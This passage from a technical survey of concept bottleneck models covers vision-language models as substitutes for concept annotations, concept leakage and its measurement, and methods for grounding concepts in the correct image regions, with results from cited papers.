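Most of these gains come from models with a fixed rule. The soft ontology prior, MatLP and both prototype methods that save annotation all had the correct rule from the start. According to Marconato and colleagues, the benefits of many such methods don't carry over to joint reasoning shortcuts.

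The exclusive-or counts show why this happens with reconstruction, which rules out maps that merge combinations of bits. With a fixed rule, that leaves three of the 15 unintended maps, and renaming the bits or their values undoes all three. When the rule is learned, 16 of the 160 joint shortcuts remain. These mix the bits, so renaming can't undo them, but a decoder can still rebuild the image because no information is missing. Entropy and contrastive terms leave the same 16, which is consistent with the finding that they didn't improve the concepts of models that learned odd-or-even sums.

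Annotations help in both settings, but they constrain only the extractor, so they were not enough in the earlier test on missing digit pairs. Prototypes would have the same limit because they also fix the digits but not the rule. Marconato and colleagues write that it is unknown whether stronger remedies for joint shortcuts exist.

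## Can pretrained vision-language models replace human concept annotations?

People must annotate concepts image by image, whereas a vision-language model such as CLIP needs only a written description of each concept. Whether its labels can replace human ones depends on how closely the two agree.

### How a pretrained model supplies concepts

CLIP contains one network that turns an image x into an embedding, E<sub>I</sub>(x), and another that does the same for a phrase t. Its training makes the two embeddings similar when an image and a caption belong together. The score for concept j, described by the phrase t<sub>j</sub>, is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings:

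$$c_j = \frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(t_j)\rVert}$$

Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes these scores for the training images and then trains a concept extractor to reproduce them. LaBo, from the same year, passes the scores straight to the inference layer, so it has to run CLIP on every new image.

Other systems label each concept as present or absent. *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes in an image. It filters out poor detections and trains its extractor on the remaining labels. It can also train on the boxed parts alone, which discourages the extractor from relying on the background. A developer can also ask a language model that accepts images a question such as "Does the image contain a moustache?"

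All these systems need a list of concepts first, and a language model often writes it. Published lists for the bird photographs included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice", neither of which a photograph of a bird can show.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activations, a, from a hidden layer h in which only a few units are active at a time:

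$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most hidden units to zero. The hidden layer usually has more units than a has dimensions, so each unit can specialise in one recognisable thing, such as fur. The developer uses these units as concepts and names them afterwards. Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, names each unit with the phrase whose CLIP embedding is closest to the unit's weights in W<sub>D</sub>.

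### Why pretraining might help

Unlike the label "stop", captions distinguish pedestrians from red lights. A model must tell the two apart to match "a woman crossing the street" with one photograph and "a red traffic light" with another. Marconato and colleagues therefore expect pretraining to work partly like concept annotation and partly like training on many tasks at once. They think a model quite likely has to separate elementary concepts, such as colour and shape, to match so many images with their captions.

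Even if they are right, a model could separate two concepts internally and still match a phrase with the wrong one.

### A test against human annotations

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine-made concept labels with existing human ones on three datasets:

- Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes with one object. The 42 concepts are colours, shapes and sizes, and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
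- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The 39 concepts include glasses and hair colour, and the task is to predict gender.
- The bird photographs and their 112 attributes are those from the 2020 experiments.

Every method used the dataset's own list of concepts, so a bad list can't explain the results. The table gives precision first, then recall. Precision is the share of a machine's positive labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human positive labels that the machine also gave. LLaVA, used here in a small version, is a language model that accepts images.

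| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for colours and shapes, which pretraining was supposed to separate. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes differ too much from the models' training images. These concepts are also harder to label than they sound, because the model has to determine whether the wall, the background or the object is red.

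LLaVA's high scores on birds may overstate its ability to recognize attributes in images. Each question began with the image's class, so LLaVA could have answered from what it had learned about the species without using the photograph. Such an answer would usually count as correct, because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same attributes.

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on these labels. The next table gives the F1 score for the answers, followed by a score for the concepts.

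| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Trained on LLaVA's answers | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The paper calls the concept score an AUC, but the values don't look like AUCs. It gives LaBo 0.31 on the shapes, below the 0.5 that guessing would give, while a later paper by some of the same researchers gives 0.72. The scores are still useful for comparing models within the table.

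Debole and colleagues conclude that answer accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. On the face images, the model trained on human annotations had by far the best concepts, yet three others predicted the answer better. On the bird images, choosing between Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM by answer accuracy would have meant picking the one with much worse concepts.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how a bottleneck can be accurate whatever its concepts mean. Suppose an ordinary classifier computes Wφ(x) from the pretrained features φ(x) of an image. A linear bottleneck computes W<sub>F</sub>W<sub>C</sub>φ(x), where W<sub>C</sub> produces the concepts and W<sub>F</sub> the answer. If there are at least as many concepts as features, even a random W<sub>C</sub> will almost always have a left inverse W<sub>C</sub><sup>+</sup>, and the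 inference layer can learn

$$W_F = W\,W_C^{+}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_F W_C\,\varphi(x) = W\varphi(x)$$

The bottleneck then gives exactly the same answers as the ordinary classifier. The models Debole and colleagues tested had too few concepts for an exact match, but some published models have thousands. The same methods had scored higher on the birds in their original papers, which used much longer concept lists. Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list lets more information through even if its concepts mean nothing.

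CLIP dates from 2021, and this version of LLaVA was small even for 2025. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because those cost more to run, and far stronger ones were available by late 2026. The poor labels for colours and shapes are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would label them. The models' age matters less for the gap between accurate answers and good concepts, because the algebra above applies to any pretrained features.

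### Adding a few hundred annotated images

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a pretrained model with a small number of human annotations. Their method, VH-CBM, doesn't correct the machine's labels one by one. It ignores them and keeps only the pretrained model's image embeddings:

1. A frozen pretrained network turns every image into an embedding z.
2. People annotate the concepts on a few images.
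3. For each concept, a Gaussian process spreads these annotations to the other images. This is a statistical method that predicts a value from known values nearby and becomes less certain further away from them.
4. The inference layer trains on the predicted concepts and the task labels of all the training images.

The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their embeddings:

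$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\Big)$$

Training sets the scale α and the length ρ. K falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of ρ and to about 1% at 3ρ. An annotated image therefore mostly affects its close neighbours, much as a labelled prototype does.

The experiments began with 40 fully annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. That was 0.71% of the training images for the shapes, 1.4% for the faces, 4.8% for a set of skin lesions and 7% for the birds. The table gives the concept AUC.

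| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without human annotations | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model, 340 images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| VH-CBM with DINO, 340 images | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model, all images | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

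Much of the gain comes from the annotations. On the shapes and faces, an ordinary bottleneck model trained on the same number of annotated images did almost as well as VH-CBM. On the birds, VLG-CBM had already reached 0.91 without any human annotations, so there was little room for improvement. VH-CBM had a clearer advantage in calibration, with an error of 0.02 to 0.04 on every dataset, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the other models.

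LaBo, which matches phrases with CLIP's image embeddings, scored 0.72 on the shapes, while VH-CBM reached 0.95 with CLIP embeddings and 340 annotated images. The embeddings evidently separated the colours and shapes quite well, as Marconato and colleagues expected, but the phrases didn't identify them accurately. DINO, which learned from images without any text, did at least as well as CLIP, so VH-CBM doesn't need a model trained on text.

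Annotating even a few hundred images can take a lot of work. Recording all 112 attributes for 340 birds requires about 38,000 judgements. VH-CBM reduces this work because, after the first 40 images, annotators label only the concepts with the least certain predictions.

### Concepts nobody asked about

Checking every image for every concept with a detector takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues used 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a detector called OWLv2 to check each photograph only for the concepts that a language model had listed for that photograph's class. In their main experiments, they recorded every other concept as absent.

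Suppose the concept list for "tench", a freshwater fish, includes "a pond", but the list for "beer glass" doesn't. A photograph of a beer glass beside a pond is then labeled "no pond". Over many such examples, the "pond" unit learns to respond to ponds only in classes that usually have them, so its output also contains information about the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trace leakage in VLG-CBM to this practice of choosing which concepts to check for by class.

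To see how often such labels are wrong, Shi and colleagues had people check 453 concept-image pairs from 151 images. When the detector had reported a concept, people agreed that it was present 90.7% of the time. They also checked concepts that the detector hadn't been asked about but that the trained model gave a high value, and 72.9% of those were present too, so recording them as absent was usually a mistake. The 72.9% figure doesn't apply to all unqueried concepts, since most of the thousands on the list are surely absent from any one photograph.

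The remedy is to leave unknown labels out of the loss. If Ω is the set of pairs of an image i and a concept k that have a label, the model minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} L\big(\hat c_{ik},\, c_{ik}\big)$$

where L is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. With this change, an average of 106 more unqueried concepts per image rose above a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly moved, from 81.9% to 81.4%, so a developer who watched only the accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer either version. Shi and colleagues recommend the masked loss whenever annotations are incomplete.

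Detectors can also accept false descriptions of objects that are in the image, and masking can't fix this. Shi and colleagues wrote 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", with only one phrase in each pair true of the image. OWLv2 accepted 99.6% of the true phrases but also 97% of the false ones, apparently because it found the named objects either way. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, accepted 89% of the true phrases and 19% of the false ones. GPT-4o had helped write the phrases, which may have favoured it, but the gap is large.

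### When is a name given afterwards correct?

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of unqueried concepts because every unit has a value for every image, but its units have no names. Suppose the ten images that activate a unit most strongly all show ripe tomatoes. "Tomato", "red" and "round" would then fit the unit equally well. Task labels leave the same kind of ambiguity. A green tomato that doesn't activate the unit would rule out "tomato" and "round".

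A correct name for a unit must predict which images the unit responds to and which it ignores, including images that weren't used to choose the name. The images that activate the unit most strongly don't show whether it ignores other images of the same concept. A unit may respond only to dogs but ignore most of them, so "dog" would be the wrong name even though every top image shows a dog. Choosing the closest phrase in CLIP's embedding space provides even weaker evidence, because some phrase is always closest, even if none fits.

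In M-CBM, a method by De Santis and colleagues, the language model GPT-4.1 is given ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images are chosen to look similar to the active ones. GPT-4.1 then proposes a short name for the unit.

They still regard the name as "only a hypothesis" about what the unit does, so they don't use the unit itself as the concept. The language model labels whether the named property appears in each of up to about 1,000 images per concept, and they train a new concept layer on those labels with the masked loss. The name no longer has to describe the original unit, because a new unit is trained to match the name. But if the language model misapplies the name, the new unit will learn the mistake, and there are no human annotations to reveal it.

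In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) keep the original units but reduce their number before naming them. They first train an opaque classifier on the same pretrained features. They then add one unit at a time to the bottleneck, choosing the one that best accounts for what the bottleneck still misses in the opaque classifier's predictions. This leaves a few dozen units, where other methods keep thousands, and Stammer and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to the opaque classifier's.

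With so few units, each name can be tested more thoroughly. An automated system can edit an image, for example by changing an object's colour but not its shape, and check whether the unit's value changes. This is stronger evidence than a set of top images, because it separates properties that usually occur together. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the results. Even if a name is correct, the inference layer may use the concept only because it occurs with the right answer in the training data.

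### When the rule itself requires wrong concepts

A pretrained model can also supply the concepts for a neuro-symbolic predictor, in which a fixed program computes the answer from them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with using systems such as Scallop to train a network through the program from task labels. The pretrained models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received only instructions and no further training.

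The pretrained models did better than the trained networks by 39 percentage points on family relationships described in text and by 15 on questions about drawn scenes. The trained networks did better by 11 points on sums of handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves.

Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong, to see whether Scallop had identified the concepts more accurately. It usually had not, since its concepts were correct in none of these cases for the family relationships, 14% for the drawn scenes and 16% for the leaves. These figures don't measure how often Scallop's concepts are wrong overall, because the sample includes only questions that Gemini got wrong.

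Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. In one example, Gemini extracted the right facts from a story, but the program lacked the rules to derive the answer from them. Scallop's network incorrectly predicted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then reached the correct answer.

This differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the rule β is correct and the true concepts g would also have given the right label y:

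$$\text{reasoning shortcut: } \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) = y \qquad\qquad \text{faulty rule: } \beta(\alpha(g)) = y \neq \beta(g)$$

When the rule is faulty, the true concepts give the wrong answer, so training pushes the network away from them. Concept annotations would then conflict with the task labels, and the developer has to repair the rule. Stein and colleagues use "symbol hallucination" both for this situation and for the one where true and wrong concepts fit the labels equally well. Their example from the drawn scenes is closer to an ordinary shortcut, because Scallop predicted the wrong size for an object that didn't affect the answer.

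Marconato and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a problem of prompted language models, citing another 2025 paper by the same group. In this comparison, however, the wrong symbols came from the networks trained on task labels. Gemini's concepts didn't depend on the program, so a faulty program led to a wrong answer that a developer could notice and trace.

The leaves are a less clear case. The program uses a database of species to identify a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. When Stein and colleagues showed people the photographs, a majority disagreed with Scallop about the edge (59%) and the shape (60%), but people also often disagreed with each other, and on texture they agreed barely more than chance. One leaf looked oblong because it was folded. Gemini labeled it oblong, while Scallop labeled it elliptical, the typical shape for the species. Which label is right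 depends on whether "shape" means the shape of the leaf itself or the shape visible in the photograph, which the program doesn't specify.

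## Can a concept that matches its annotations still mean something else?

If every training image has correct concept annotations and a model's concepts match all of them, the model has no reasoning shortcut on those images, because a shortcut produces wrong concept values. Its rule may still be wrong, as in the test with missing digit pairs, and the concepts themselves can fail in two ways. The first is leakage, in which a concept's exact score, such as 0.7 instead of 0.8, carries information about the answer that the concept's name doesn't cover. In the second, the extractor reaches the right value from the wrong evidence, for example by inferring the colour of a bird's tail from its head. Neither failure lowers concept accuracy as long as new images resemble the training images.

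### How a correct concept can leak the answer

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs usually have both, so the true concepts can't be used to tell them apart. The made-up scores below show how a model can still separate them using an inference layer that subtracts "tail" from "fur" and answers "cat" if the result is positive.

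| Photograph | "Fur" | "Tail" | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | Dog |
| Cat, after a user sets "tail" to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | Dog |
| Cat, after a user sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |

All the predicted scores are above 0.5, so the model is right about every concept and every answer. But when a user sees the cat's tail and sets that concept to 1, the answer changes to "dog", because the correct value overwrites part of the signal that distinguished cats from dogs.

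Joint training encourages this because errors in the answer can change the concepts. Lowering one of the two concept scores from 0.8 to 0.7 adds about 0.13 to the concept loss for each image. Without the leak, the model can only guess between cat and dog, which gives a task loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the inference layer gives the small difference enough weight, leaking lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 5. With scores of 0.80 and 0.79, leaking would lower the total loss up to a λ of about 55. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

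The leak is so useful here because the concept list is incomplete. If the list included a concept that separates cats from dogs, such as muzzle shape, the model could get the answer without the leak.

### The early demonstrations

Leakage can also occur when the extractor never receives a task label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and then trained an extractor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values contained no information about whether a digit was odd. The researchers froze the extractor and trained an inference layer to predict oddness from its two scores. The layer was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

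The scores varied with the shape of the digit even though the correct value was always "no". Both scores correlated with the direction along which the images differed most, and a model could predict whether a digit was odd with 86% accuracy from that direction alone.

The concepts don't even need a meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and created concepts by splitting the images at random according to their pixel values. The table shows how accurately a model predicted whether a digit was even, first from the true 0-or-1 values of these concepts and then from an extractor's exact scores.

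| Random concepts | From 0-or-1 values | From exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

Even the 0-or-1 values helped, because a random division still tends to group similar images. The exact scores added up to 14 percentage points.

A third test left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concept list covered only the first two. Those two numbers determine the label when they have the same sign, which happens half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so a model that uses only the two true concepts can be at most 75% accurate. Mahinpei and colleagues put this limit at about 83%, although their own network reached 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90%, and each of its two units predicted the sign of the third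 number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

They then gave the model a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it. Annotating all three concepts didn't remove all the leakage either, since each unit still predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar effect in the knee X-rays when they trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. The joint models predicted the grade with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while models given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The single unit must have carried more information about the grade than its concept did.

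### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C<sub>i</sub> be the true value of a concept, Ĉ<sub>i</sub> the model's output for it, and Y the task label. Their two scores build on the differences

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) - I(C_i; C_j)$$

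A positive value on the left means the output contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. A positive value on the right means it contains more information about another concept than it should. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" provides 0 bits about the answer, but the model's score for "fur" determines it, so the leakage is 1 bit if the two animals are equally common.

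Parisini and colleagues found that these scores predicted well how a model responds to corrections. They identified four causes of leakage: too little weight on the concept loss, an incomplete concept list, an inference layer that can't express the correct rule, and concept representations that can hold too much information. The last cause affects concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. These models leaked substantially in their tests.

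*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes another measure based on information theory and links leakage to concepts that don't suffice to predict the label. Insufficient concepts are an important cause, but leakage can occur without them. In the three-number test, the units leaked even though the list of concepts was complete.

### Limiting the information in a concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual concept loss rewards a unit for containing the information in its annotation but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, a unit could encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

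They add a penalty that, apart from constant factors, amounts to

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - \mu(c_j)\big)^2$$

Here z<sub>j</sub>(x) is the unit's output for image x, and μ(c<sub>j</sub>) is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty reaches zero only if the unit gives the same output for every image with the same concept value, so the output for "fur" could no longer differ between cats and dogs. The model also adds random noise to each output, which hides small differences that remain.

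To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some task-relevant properties out of the concept list. They measured leakage by estimating the percentage of uncertainty about those properties that a model's internal values removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed.

| Images | Standard network | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 33.5 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 11.0 |
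| Objects on a robot arm | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Drawn shapes | 45.5 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Faces | 10.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

On three of the five datasets, the ordinary bottleneck retained at least as much of this information as a network without concepts. The strongest penalty reduced the amount retained on all five, though only slightly on the bird dataset, and concept accuracy on the face and bird datasets fell by less than one percentage point. However, the penalty can reduce task accuracy, because an incomplete concept list omits information needed to predict the answer.

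### What hard concepts cost

A simpler remedy is to pass only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. Havasi and colleagues tested such hard concepts on the birds and on hospital records, with a complete concept list for each. The hospital task was to predict a score that warns of a patient's deterioration, using concepts such as "severe fever". In the table, a case counts towards concept accuracy only if the model gets all its concepts right.

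| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, one concept at a time | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

Answer accuracy with ordinary hard concepts was lower than with the best soft model, by about three percentage points on the birds and one on the hospital records. The true loss on the birds may be larger, because the hard models had a more flexible inference layer than the soft ones. But corrections improved the hard models' answers, while they made the jointly trained soft models' answers worse.

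Havasi and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to these models predicting each concept separately. A hard model can then predict both "fur" and "scales" for the same animal, and its inference layer gets no information about how uncertain either value was. The model in the last row of the table predicts concepts one after another, using the earlier values to predict the later ones. This recovered most of the loss on the birds and all of it on the hospital records, but training took about five and seven times as long, respectively, as for an ordinary soft model.

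For incomplete concept lists, they add a side channel, a set of unnamed 0-or-1 concepts that the model learns for itself. They also estimate how much of the relevant information the named concepts c contain:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y;\, c)}{I(y;\, c, x)}$$

In the three-number task, the first two signs provide half a bit of information about the label and the full input provides one bit, so completeness is 0.5. A developer can also make predictions without the side channel, which lowers accuracy but ensures that they depend only on the named concepts.

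### When leakage is harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because most real concept lists are incomplete. Its main example uses only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. The second model had almost the same concept AUC (93.7% against 93.9%), and its answers improved when users supplied true concept values.

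Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked information covers what the concept list leaves out and is separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. The model for cats and dogs fails the second condition because the same number holds both the concept and the leaked information.

Even benign leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections work, because the inference layer may ignore the concepts and rely on the unnamed units. Some leaky models barely responded to corrections when the concept list was incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a second copy of the task loss, computed after replacing the predicted concepts with their true values:

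$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This trains the inference layer to combine correct concepts with the leaked information. In one model, it increased training time by only about 10%. With a heavy weight on this term, corrections also worked in the models where they had previously failed.

The paper also questions whether such a model is any less interpretable. For each species, the five largest weights in the leaky model's inference layer shared an average of 4.3 entries with those of the independently trained model, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the independent model. But this comparison leaves out the remaining weights. The leaky model was 26 points more accurate, and 500 small contributions can add up to a large effect that no named concept explains.

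Leakage is therefore harmless for someone who wants accurate answers and working corrections, as long as corrections leave the additional information intact and the inference layer still uses the concepts. It is a problem for someone who needs to know everything that influenced an answer, such as an auditor checking whether a medical model uses a patient's sex. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not rule out the risk that leaked information depends on cues that change in new settings.

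### Right values from the wrong evidence

Hard concepts and information penalties don't control which part of the image an extractor uses. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. In bird photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so leakage from the task labels can't be the only reason.

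Saliency maps can be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing methods may not suit bottleneck models. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a model could predict the length of a bird's bill when the bill was not visible.

The annotations probably encourage this, since they give every bird of a species the same attributes, visible or not. When a branch hides the legs, the extractor has to infer their colour from other parts of the bird to match the "leg colour" annotation. This works for familiar species, but it would fail on a bird that combined a familiar body with legs of a different colour.

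### Changing distant parts of an image

A more direct test is to alter the image and see whether the concept's score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered either the region a concept refers to or the region of an unrelated concept. The table shows the average change in the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
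|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawn shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the bird images, covering the part a concept describes had barely more effect on its prediction than covering a different part. In one example, the prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same when the tail was blacked out. The ordinary model did much better on the drawn shapes, where the shape in one position gave no information about the shapes in the others.

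Raman and colleagues also searched for the change outside a concept's region that would most affect the concept's score. On the drawn shapes, such changes could move the ordinary model's score across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even though its concept accuracy was perfect. This shows how easily someone could manipulate the score, but not which evidence the model normally uses.

The two tests can give conflicting results. Concept embedding models were less sensitive to the worst-case changes, with a maximum shift of 0.72, which is why Raman and colleagues consider them promising. But covering the wrong shape affected these models almost as much as covering the right one.

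Raman and colleagues compared images with the same true concept value and measured how far apart the model's scores for them could be. This gap shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts. Varied combinations make it harder to predict one concept from another, so the extractor is more likely to use the right evidence for each.

### Training with marked regions

The evidence-aligned model of November 2026, EA-CBM, uses annotations that mark where a concept appears. As *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* explains, it divides the image into a grid, calculates a value for each concept in every cell, and averages these values to get the concept's score. Three additional training terms use the marked regions:

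- The first trains the model to recognise which concept a marked region shows.
- The second rewards high values inside the region and low values outside it.
- The third blurs parts of the image and rewards the model if the score falls more when the marked region is blurred than when another part is.

The model needs the marked regions only during training. To evaluate the model, the researchers found the point in each image that contributed most to a concept's score and centered a 90-by-90-pixel window on that point. The Concept Trustworthiness Score is the percentage of cases in which this window touches the marked region. This test is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of the image.

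The next table compares EA-CBM with and without the three region terms. It also shows mean average precision, which measures how well the concept scores rank images that have the concept above those that don't.

| Images | Trustworthiness: best of 12 other models | Trustworthiness: without / with region terms | Precision: without / with region terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 56.0 | 39.9 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 88.5 |
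| Animals and vehicles | 59.5 | 35.6 / 89.7 | 90.1 / 90.1 |
| Monuments | 64.5 | 49.2 / 91.3 | 79.0 / 81.5 |
| Computer-drawn birds | 88.2 | 33.2 / 99.6 | 99.0 / 99.4 |
| Real birds | 56.2 | 17.8 / 98.4 | 32.8 / 32.0 |
| Faces | 91.3 | 64.8 / 99.9 | 73.4 / 73.2 |

The comparison with other models favours EA-CBM because most of them didn't receive marked regions, so comparing EA-CBM with and without its region terms is more informative. On the computer-drawn birds, both versions predicted the concepts almost perfectly, but only the version with the region terms usually based its scores on the right part of the bird. Checking the concept predictions alone would not have revealed this difference.

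EA-CBM needs few marked regions. With concept labels and marked regions on only 5% of the training images, it scored between 68 and 99.8, which was 3 to 29 points above the best other model on each dataset. Its task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

A high trustworthiness score doesn't guarantee that a concept depends strongly on the right evidence. When the researchers removed the marked region, the concept's score fell by 0.2 to 3.3 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Removing other regions lowered it by up to 0.2, so at the low end the marked region may have mattered little more than any other. A high trustworthiness score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. On the real birds, EA-CBM's trustworthiness score was 98, but its mean average precision was only 32%.
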